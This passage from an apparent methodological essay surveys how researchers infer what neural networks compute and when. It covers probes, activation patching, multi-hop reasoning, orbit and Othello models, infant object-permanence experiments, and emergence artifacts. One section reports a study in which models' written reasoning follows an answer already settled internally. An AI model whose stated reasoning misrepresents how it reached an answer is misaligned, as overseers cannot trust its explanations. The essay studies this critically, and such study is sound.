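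Mixing in examples from earlier stages, which still contained written steps, made no difference when the model had to reason entirely in latent states. When the model could write its later steps in words, responsiveness was 53%, compared with 10% for the standard run, but accuracy was lower. None of these models matched the 72.5% of the model that wrote every step. The changes helped on one task with one small model, and even a responsive model could be relying on some other shortcut that happens to track the edits.

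### A middle step that works in other questions

Replacing a state with noise shows whether the network needs it, but not what the state represents. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a more specific test in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on single facts, such as "Ann, mother, Ruth", and on two-step questions, such as "Ann, mother, employer". Some facts appeared both alone and inside the two-step training questions, and others appeared only alone.

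The network learned in three phases. It first memorised the training data, including the answers to the two-step questions. It then learned to answer new two-step questions built from facts it had already seen in other two-step questions. Finally, and more slowly, it learned to answer two-step questions whose first fact it had seen only on its own.

Suppose one question asks for the birthplace of Ann's mother, who is Ruth, and a second asks for the birthplace of Ben's teacher. In the test Ye and colleagues used, the hidden state at "mother" in Ann's question replaces the state at "teacher" in Ben's. If the network then names Ruth's birthplace, the state represents Ruth even in a question about someone else. Ordinary patching often measures only whether the answer changes, which could happen for many reasons.

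These swaps almost never worked until the network could answer new questions, even though the middle entity could already be read from the same hidden states. For facts that appeared inside two-step questions, Ye and colleagues' readout gave the right entity 92.1% of the time in the first phase and 98.8% in the second.

This early success occurs because the network has received only "Ann, mother" when it reaches the word "mother", and its training on single facts requires it to answer "Ruth" at that point. It therefore produces "Ruth" there whether or not it will use that answer in the next step.

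The network later came to represent each entity more consistently. Its hidden states for Ruth when it reached her as Ann's mother became more like those when it reached her as someone else's boss. In larger networks, this similarity levelled off while accuracy was still rising, so Ye and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient. The network also has to learn how to use its representation of Ruth in the second step.

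This second step still depended on the training questions. If no training question had used "Ruth works for Harlow" as its second step, the network failed on every kind of new question that needed it there, even though it had learned the fact and could use it as a first step. Without such questions, the test set would have made the network appear to have a general ability to combine facts.

Ye and colleagues go further and call the third phase "illusory", because it relies on a similarity between hidden states that other training questions had created. That seems too strong. The ability is narrow but real, since the network does appear to reach these answers through the middle entity, which is what the test was meant to detect.

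Small networks sometimes learn the expected computation instead of a shortcut. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on questions that took two to four steps. In their larger dataset, 20,000 training questions were enough for two steps. With four steps, the model was only 6.3% accurate after training on 1 million questions, but it reached 100% with 2 million, about an eighth of all possible questions. Probes and activation patching indicated that the fully accurate model worked out the intermediate entities in order, from lower layers to higher ones.

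### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

A model may already have settled on its answer when it starts to write out its reasoning, so the text may not be direct evidence of how it reached that answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this with two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final choice among four options in three ways. They applied a probe to the hidden states up to that point, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, and they asked another language model whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

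Linear probes on single tokens did little better than guessing, so Boppana and colleagues used a probe that learns how much weight to give each token's hidden state. On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, this probe often found DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe gave that answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. Stopping generation once the probe's confidence reached 95% would have saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

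If the answer is already settled, the later text is weak evidence of how the model reached it. In one response, the model wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence barely changed. Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative", which suggests a pretence that the experiment does not show. Explanations often put the conclusion last, and the text may describe the same facts that led the model to its early answer. An early answer also need not be a shortcut, since a question that only requires recall may need no written steps.

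The written steps mattered more on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the reader of the text became more accurate as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the harder questions, accuracy from the hidden states and from the text rose at nearly the same rate. The difference would also be zero if the probe stayed ahead of the reader by a constant amount. For GPT-OSS, the two datasets differed less, with 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

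Smaller models also seemed to depend more on the reasoning text. In a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The probe's prediction for the larger model sometimes changed during the reasoning too. On a question about Python 3, the probe gave 90% confidence to an answer that would have been right for Python 2, then switched when the difference between the versions came up in the text.

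Remarks that signalled a change of direction, such as reconsidering or backtracking, were about half as common in responses where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045). Such remarks therefore tend to accompany real uncertainty. But they did not reliably come just before or after a change in the probe's prediction, so they are a poor guide to when the model's internal answer changed.

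Another study, *Why2Speak* (2026), probed a model that reasons in writing before it decides whether to act or abstain, and found that the decision formed very late. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe's AUC was only 0.64–0.68, about the same as the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text. At the end it reached 0.976. This is good evidence that the decision was not settled at the start, but weaker evidence that the written reasons produced it, because by the end the probe may be detecting a conclusion that the model has just written down.

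### One picture from two networks

In all these experiments, researchers try to infer a computation from its effects on answers. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks in which they could see every answer and every hidden unit. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so a single picture shows all of a network's answers. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and a program bred new variations from them. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull.

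The Picbreeder network and the trained network produce pictures that look identical. In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and later layers build both halves of the face from them. The trained network shows no such symmetry until its final layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make the skull wink, while similar changes in the trained network only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it handles one regularity in several unconnected ways, and "entangled" because it mixes features that should be separate.

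They suspect that language models have the same problem, but their evidence is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests it had no single procedure for adding. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean it has such a procedure or only that its separate procedures now cover more cases.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference matters when the networks have to learn something new. In their simplest experiment, the task was to output |x|, the size of a number without its sign. One network had this structure built in by hand:

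f(x) = k · (max(0, x) + max(0, −x))

In the hand-built network, a single weight k sets the slope on both sides of zero. Other networks learned the same function by gradient descent. Lehman and Stanley then trained all of them on positive numbers only, lowering the slope in small steps from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again, 20 times. The hand-built network still gave nearly correct answers for negative numbers, while the others got much worse. When Lehman and Stanley repeatedly changed one part of a picture, the Picbreeder networks also preserved the rest better than trained copies did.

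The advantage disappeared when the new task did not fit the structure, such as painting an X on one side of the skull. In the |x| experiment, the hand-built network forgot more than the others when the target was jagged. The test also can't show that one shared rule is better than two separate ones. A network with separate units for positive and negative numbers would forget nothing either, because training on one side would not change the units for the other, so the results are better evidence against entangled features than against duplicated ones.

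### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues also used new tasks to look for differences that a score does not reveal. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, even though the orbits follow directly from those forces.

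A program that searches for formulas produced a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same program recovered Newton's law from a model given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities. The network did not necessarily contain five laws, since a search program will return some formula for any set of bad predictions.

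Vafa and colleagues train a network on many small invented tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, then check how it treats new inputs. For example, if two sequences of moves in the board game Othello lead to the same board, the network should give both the same answer, and it should usually tell different boards apart. They call this method an "inductive bias probe", although it measures answers, not hidden states. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, no better than a network that started from random weights (0.71). It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, worse than the other network's 0.84.

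The trained network tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. It could predict moves without distinguishing these boards, and its training required nothing more, but confusing them hurts its performance on a task that depends on the whole board.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that modest changes to the design determined what such a network learned about orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting vector, which made it hard for the network to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network could see. The table shows how well linear probes recovered two kinds of quantity, with a score of 1 meaning perfect recovery.

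| Past positions available | Forces on the planet | Shape of its orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given two positions of a planet represented forces, as Newton did. A network given 100 positions represented the ellipse along which the planet moved, as Kepler did. The second network also predicted future positions more accurately, because noise in any one position affected it less.

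### Whether an unexpected mechanism is a defect

Kumar and colleagues ask, as an objection to their own argument, why it should matter how the network draws the skull if the skull looks right. On this view, a capability depends only on behaviour, and an unexpected mechanism is a defect only if it fails on new inputs. The orbit experiments support this. An ellipse exactly describes the orbit of one planet around a fixed sun, and the network that used ellipses made better predictions than the one that used forces. Liu and colleagues speculate, however, that forces would work better in unfamiliar situations.

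Someone who holds this view can still accept most of the failures described here. The models failed on Jin and colleagues' edited puzzles, and Ye and colleagues' network failed on questions that required it to use a familiar fact in an unfamiliar position. Both the puzzles and the questions were new inputs, and behaviour was enough to reveal the problem once the researchers had some idea of which computation to test for.

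The skull is a harder case because the two networks agree on every pixel and there are no new inputs to test them on. If nobody trains them further, the difference between them has no practical consequence. Kumar and colleagues answer that what matters is whether a network can build on what it has learned. Lehman and Stanley's results support this claim for further training that suits the network's structure. How much the mechanism matters therefore depends on what people will do with the network.

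Nobody can test a language model on every input, so evidence about its mechanism also helps to predict untested answers. If a model relies on where people live, it will probably be wrong about a mother who works outside the town, and a researcher can test this by asking about one. But if "capability" means working out the answer by way of Ruth, behaviour alone can't define it.

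## Inferring stages of development from test scores

Test scores show only the order in which a network's answers became good enough to pass. If it passes two-step questions at one checkpoint and three-step questions at a later one, it did not necessarily learn to combine two facts before it learned to combine three. Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar problem with infants, whose apparent age of understanding depends on whether a test requires them to reach or only to look.

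### Infants who look before they search

The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants younger than about nine months do not understand that hidden objects continue to exist, an understanding he called object permanence. His main evidence was that these infants do not try to lift a cloth after seeing someone cover a toy with it, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys.

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, used a test that doesn't require searching. They showed infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. Then they put a box behind it. The screen either stopped when it reached the box or seemed to pass through the space the box occupied. The infants looked longer at the second, impossible event. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old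 Infants*, found the same in 4½-month-olds and in 3½-month-olds who had lost interest in the screen quickly. By this measure, object permanence arrives four or five months earlier than Piaget thought. To explain the gap, several researchers suggested that young infants know where a hidden toy is but can't yet combine two actions, such as lifting a cloth and then grasping what is under it.

But infants may also look longer for reasons unrelated to the hidden box. Baillargeon tested one of these reasons by showing 12 infants the same two screen movements without a box. They looked equally long at both, so the full swing was not simply more interesting.

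Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, proposed a different reason. Infants usually prefer new sights, but they sometimes prefer a familiar one that they have not finished taking in. In the original study, the full swing was the familiar movement, and it was also the impossible one. Bogartz and colleagues write looking time as a general level L, plus or minus an effect of a changed screen movement (CS), of a changed box (CB) and of impossibility (P):

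possible event: L + CS + CB − P

impossible event: L − CS + CB + P

The difference is 2P − 2CS. Infants will therefore look longer at the impossible event if it surprises them (P is positive) or if they prefer the familiar swing (CS is negative), and the original experiment can't separate these two effects.

Bogartz and colleagues familiarised 36 infants with one of three events, then tested every infant on four. If the impossible event surprised the infants, they should have looked at it longer whichever event they had seen first. Novelty and familiarity explained the looking times, with no sign that impossibility mattered. In a second experiment, infants who had seen the first event fewer times were more likely to prefer the familiar movement, as this explanation predicts.

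Their equation fits Baillargeon's control group poorly. It predicts the same preference for the full swing, −2CS, when there is no box, but her infants showed none. Perhaps 12 infants were too few to reveal it, or the new box renewed their interest in the familiar movement, which the equation doesn't allow for. The method remains in dispute. In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of 21 infants during four kinds of unexpected event and found no clear general sign of surprise. Paulus (2022) argues that researchers should stop using the method.

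Probes are disputed for the same reason. A probe can succeed by detecting a word or format that accompanies the property of interest, just as an infant can look longer at an impossible event because of a movement that accompanies the impossibility. Both methods need a control that keeps the accompanying feature but removes the property. Looking time has one advantage, because it measures the infant's own response, whereas a probe is trained on the researcher's labels.

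### One memory with two outputs

Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997), in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, tested whether infants fail to search because they can't combine actions. They taught 12 seven-month-olds to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach, then moved a screen in front of the toy. The screen was either transparent or opaque, but the infants had to pull the towel in the same way. Out of seven trials of each kind, they completed the pull this often:

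| Screen | Toy present | No toy |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Opaque | 3.2 | 2.5 |

With the opaque screen, the infants pulled only slightly more often for a toy than for nothing. The difference between the screens was clearer in a later version with a button. A lack of skill with the towel or the button can't explain this, at least in infants who managed to learn the task. (In the towel experiment, ten others did not.)

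Munakata and colleagues suggested instead that infants' memory of a hidden object strengthens gradually, and that a weak memory is enough for looking but not for reaching. They built a small network to show how this could work. At each time step, its input gave the positions of a ball and a barrier. The barrier moved in front of the ball, hid it for three to seven steps and moved away. The network's 15 hidden units combined each new input with a trace of their own earlier activity. Training adjusted the connections to reduce the network's errors in predicting the next input.

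While the barrier covers the ball, the input is the same as if there were no ball, so the network can predict the ball's return only if its hidden units keep a trace of it. Munakata and colleagues isolated this trace by subtracting the hidden units' activity in a matching sequence without a ball. The trace was weak after 100 rounds of training and much stronger after 1,000, and it faded the longer the ball stayed hidden.

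They then gave the network a second output, which stood for reaching. It had the same task and used the same hidden units as the first output, which stood for looking. But it started learning later and learned at a tenth of the rate, and its errors did not change the hidden units. At an intermediate stage, the network showed the same pattern as seven-month-olds: the looking output responded to hidden balls, while the reaching output responded to visible balls but hardly at all to hidden ones.

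A simplified version shows why these results are consistent. Suppose an output works when its weight times the strength of the memory exceeds 0.5, and a visible ball has strength 1. The looking output, with a weight of 1.6, works for a hidden ball once the memory's strength exceeds 0.31. The reaching output, with a weight of 0.7, already works for a visible ball but needs a strength above 0.71 for a hidden one. If the memory of the hidden ball strengthened steadily from 0 to 1, the two outputs would therefore start working for hidden balls at widely separated times, even though the memory never changed suddenly.

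Munakata and colleagues tested whether the network's later success in reaching depended on its memory or its reaching output. When the output had just begun to respond to hidden balls, they froze its connections and let the memory continue to develop. Reaching improved about as much as in the normal network. When they froze the memory instead, reaching still improved, but it remained much more sensitive to how long the ball stayed hidden. A stronger memory could therefore turn failure into success without further learning in the output.

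Munakata and colleagues built the delay into the network, so it is not a finding. The network shows only that a graded memory could produce the infants' pattern, and the researchers accept that infants may instead use separate memories for looking and reaching. The result still weakens the inference from early looking to a concept that infants either have or lack. A defender of such a concept could reply that the network had learned something much narrower. It did nearly as well with new objects as with familiar ones, but it would have failed if the barrier had come from the other side. Munakata and colleagues expect that more varied experience would fix this, but they did not test this in their simulations.

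### A pass mark on a smooth curve

In a network, too, the date of an arrival can depend on the researcher's choice of pass mark. The choice can even reverse the order of two arrivals, as in this invented example:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 60% | 85% | 91% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| Skill B | 50% | 55% | 80% | 96% | 98% | 99% |

With a pass mark of 90%, the network learns A before B, but with a pass mark of 95%, it learns A two checkpoints after B.

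A pass mark can also make two stages of development look like one. In *Emulating Human Developmental Stages with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Binz and Endres (2019) trained separate networks on different amounts of data, as a stand-in for age. They counted a condition as mastered when the error rate fell below 10%. For objects that move behind a screen, the networks mastered three conditions in the same order as infants. But the networks needed the same amount of data to pass two tests of whether a box would balance, although infants pass these at about 6.5 and 12 months. The networks' errors fell slightly more slowly on the harder test, so a stricter pass mark might have separated the two.

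Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the best-known argument of this kind in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Their argument concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, but it applies equally to abilities that seem to appear suddenly during training. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that errors are independent. The probability that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰. As p rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the share of answers that are exactly right rises from 11% to 35%, 60% and 90%. If the pass mark is 95%, the model passes when p reaches 99.5% for ten-token answers, but 97.5% is enough for two-token answers. The model would therefore pass the test with longer answers later, even if it improved equally on every token.

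When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, much of the apparent jump became a smooth improvement. They also found that over 92% of the reported jumps in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

The researcher Jason Wei has replied that people want exact answers, so a jump in exact answers matters. This is true of a model's usefulness, but it doesn't show when the model changed internally. Du, Zeng and colleagues gave a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They found that on some tasks models stay at chance until their loss on ordinary text falls below a certain value, even when the score is continuous. Similarly, the test loss of the network that learned modular addition is a continuous score, yet it stayed high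 for thousands of epochs before it dropped. Continuous scores therefore remove one source of false jumps, but not every jump.

A smooth curve can also hide sudden changes. If 1,000 questions go from wrong to right in one jump, each at a different time, the average score will rise smoothly.

### A readout that is still learning

Scores can also rise because the readout has improved while the hidden states separate the answers no better than before. Take the earlier example in which margins for valid and invalid conclusions lie two standard deviations apart, and suppose that a bias towards YES fades steadily during training:

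| Threshold offset, in standard deviations | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 51% | 58% | 74% | 84% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The margins rank the conclusions equally well throughout, even though the accuracy resembles a typical learning curve, with a plateau and then a rapid rise. A researcher who used accuracy to date when the network learned logic would actually be identifying when a bias ended.

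Something similar may have happened in the Pythia models. At step 512, a probe could identify the subject's number while the models' answers were still at chance. An experiment by Matteo He and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible, because the length of such a gap depended on whether the readout was faster or slower.

### The wording of the test

A network may pass a test in one wording thousands of training steps before it passes the same test in another. Park and colleagues' image generators could draw small blue circles from exaggerated prompts at about step 6,000, but needed at least 8,000 steps to do so from ordinary prompts. At any given checkpoint, only the prompt differed. Lam-Muir's figures of 70 and 13,055 epochs, by contrast, come from two networks trained on different wordings, which may have learned at different speeds.

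The first rise in a score may have little to do with the subject of the test. In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) tracked several language models with about 7 billion parameters through 18 to 28 checkpoints each. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose suddenly after roughly 1 to 10 billion training tokens, stalled, and rose again after about 300 billion. They interpret the first rise as the models beginning to follow the task's instructions, and only the second as a growing ability to solve the tasks.

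This is plausible, because they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. A model that learns to reply with one of four permitted letters can go from 0% to about 25% without knowing any of the answers. Their probing measure supports the distinction, since it rose sharply only with the second increase. Unlike an ordinary probe, however, it predicts the activity of individual units from the correct answers, and they focused on layers that had changed a lot between checkpoints. Scoring only the models' preferences among the permitted letters would test the explanation more directly. If the explanation is right, the first rise should largely disappear.

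### A pool of questions that changes

Lam-Muir never drew the planned curve, which would have covered only questions that the network still got wrong. The number of these questions falls as training goes on. Such a curve can be misleading, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a probe is right 30% of the time on 50 easy questions and 5% of the time on 50 hard ones. The network then learns to answer 40 of the easy questions, perhaps because its readout improves. The next table shows the probe's average accuracy on the remaining questions.

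| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 at 30% | 50 at 5% | 17.5% |
| Later, if the hidden states have not changed | 10 at 30% | 50 at 5% | 9.2% |
| Later, if accuracy on every question has doubled | 10 at 60% | 50 at 10% | 18.3% |

In the second row, the average falls by almost half and information seems to have disappeared, although the hidden states have not changed. In the third row, the information has become twice as accessible on every question, but the curve looks flat.

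One solution is to compare the same 60 questions at both times. The probe's average on them was also 9.2% at the start, so this comparison shows the doubling to 18.3%. However, the network was slowest to learn these questions, so results on them may develop differently from results on the 40 that left the set.

Demographers comparing death rates between a young population and an old one face a similar problem, and they often weight each age group as if both populations had the same mix of ages. Here, the ten remaining easy questions could be weighted as if they were all 50. If accuracy had doubled on both easy and hard questions, the weighted average would be (50 × 60% + 50 × 10%) / 100 = 35%, twice the original 17.5%. This works only if the ten resemble the 40 no longer in the test, and they may not, since the network has learned those 40 but not these ten.

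A third option is to align the questions by the step at which the network first answers each one, and to probe them at set distances before that step, such as 1,000 steps earlier. But a question that the network first answers at step 500 has no hidden state from 1,000 steps earlier, so the measurements at the greatest distances come only from questions answered late, and the pool of questions still changes from one distance to the next.

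### Stages drawn from hidden states

Test scores are a poor guide to when internal changes happen, so some researchers look for stages in a network's hidden states. In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) followed speech and text models through training. The models' hidden states first developed structure corresponding to speech sounds, then to words, then to syntax. Children learn to categorise sounds, identify words and combine them in a similar order, but the models needed 100 to 10,000 times as much data.

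The comparison dates networks' abilities by their internal representations, but children's mostly by their behaviour. If children represent words or syntax before they show it, as Baillargeon argued for hidden objects, their internal dates are earlier and the difference in data is even larger. The order might also change if, for example, this delay is much longer for syntax than for sounds.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how much the method can affect when a distinction seems to appear in a model's internal representations. Reblitz-Richardson probed the language model OLMo-2 1B at 37 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart. One probe distinguished sentences that differed in a single moral word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A harder test used milder words whose moral meaning depends on context, as when someone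 lies to their parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. A third probe distinguished positive from negative wording, and a fourth distinguished correct from scrambled syntax. He dated each distinction to the first checkpoint at which the probes' average accuracy over all 16 layers reached 70%.

| Distinction | Date (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Classifier given only the words |
|---|---|---|---|
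| Single moral word | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Positive or negative word | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning in context | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Correct syntax | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The order of the dates matches the order in the last column. Distinctions that are easier to detect from the words alone appear earlier. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the dates alone can't distinguish early understanding from an easy dataset.

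The cut-off matters just as much. If it were 80%, the first two distinctions would still arrive within the first few thousand steps, but the other two would have no date. The order of the last two is also uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test of moral meaning in context with four splits of the data, which gave dates of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps. In two of the four, moral meaning in context arrived after syntax, which he tested with only one split.

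He gives better evidence that the model represents moral meaning in context. He trained a probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of the contrasting words. In the finished model, the probe was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a classifier based only on which words appeared. During training, the probe's accuracy passed the word classifier's by step 2,000 and reached 70% by step 3,000, so it gives an earlier date than the average over layers did.

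Even this test doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Words like "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are more pleasant than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty", and a probe could apply that general contrast to new words without combining them with their context. A classifier trained only on which words appear can't do this, because it learns nothing about words missing from its training data. A fairer baseline would be a classifier that uses the average of the model's own word vectors, like the one Sion used with the maze.

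Reblitz-Richardson's main proposal is to measure how much random noise it takes to bring a probe's accuracy below 60%. For single moral words, accuracy levelled off at about step 4,000, while the noise required fell from 18.3 to 4.7 by step 36,000. Most of this apparent further development disappeared when he corrected for the overall size of the hidden states, because the same amount of noise disturbs smaller states more. The corrected figures were 13.8 and 15.0. A continuous measure avoids a pass mark on accuracy, but it can still change for reasons unrelated to the property being studied.

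### Designs that make the dates more reliable

If a researcher wants to know whether a network learns to identify Ann's mother before it learns to name her employer, the safest course is to choose the questions before training and measure all of them at every checkpoint, including those the network already answers. The researcher can then report results for answered and unanswered questions separately, and use the same questions in any comparison between checkpoints.

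Researchers should test each checkpoint with several wordings of each question. If the model first answers "Who employs Ann's mother?" correctly at step 3,000 but first completes "Ann's mother works for" correctly at step 9,000, they should report a range. Choosing the best wording on some training runs and testing it on others keeps a wording that did well by chance from determining the estimate. Researchers should also repeat the training, because the random starting point can shift the estimate, as happened for Massoli and colleagues.

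Margins and their AUC should be reported alongside accuracy, because together they show whether a late arrival reflects a fading bias. The researcher can also calculate the arrival dates at several pass marks, say from 60% to 95%. If Ruth's name arrives before Harlow at every mark, the order is worth reporting. If the order changes with the mark, the two curves overlap and the results give no reason to describe them as stages. The dates also can't be more exact than the gap between checkpoints. A score that is below the mark at step 512 and above it at step 1,000 could have crossed it anywhere in between.

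For the hidden states, the researcher should refit the probe at each checkpoint and compare it with the usual baselines, an untrained network and a classifier given only the words. Neither baseline shows when the network starts to use the information. To find out, the researcher can put Vera in Ruth's place at every checkpoint and record when the answer first switches to Vera's employer. Ye and colleagues' swaps showed that a network can start using information long after it becomes accessible.

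Munakata and colleagues' freezing experiment, though impossible with infants, could also be run on language models. Starting from a checkpoint that fails the questions, the researcher would train one copy with every layer before the readout frozen, and another with only the readout frozen. If the first copy learns to pass about as soon as it would have under normal training, improvements in the readout are enough to explain why the ability appeared late. If only the second copy learns to pass, the hidden states still had to change.
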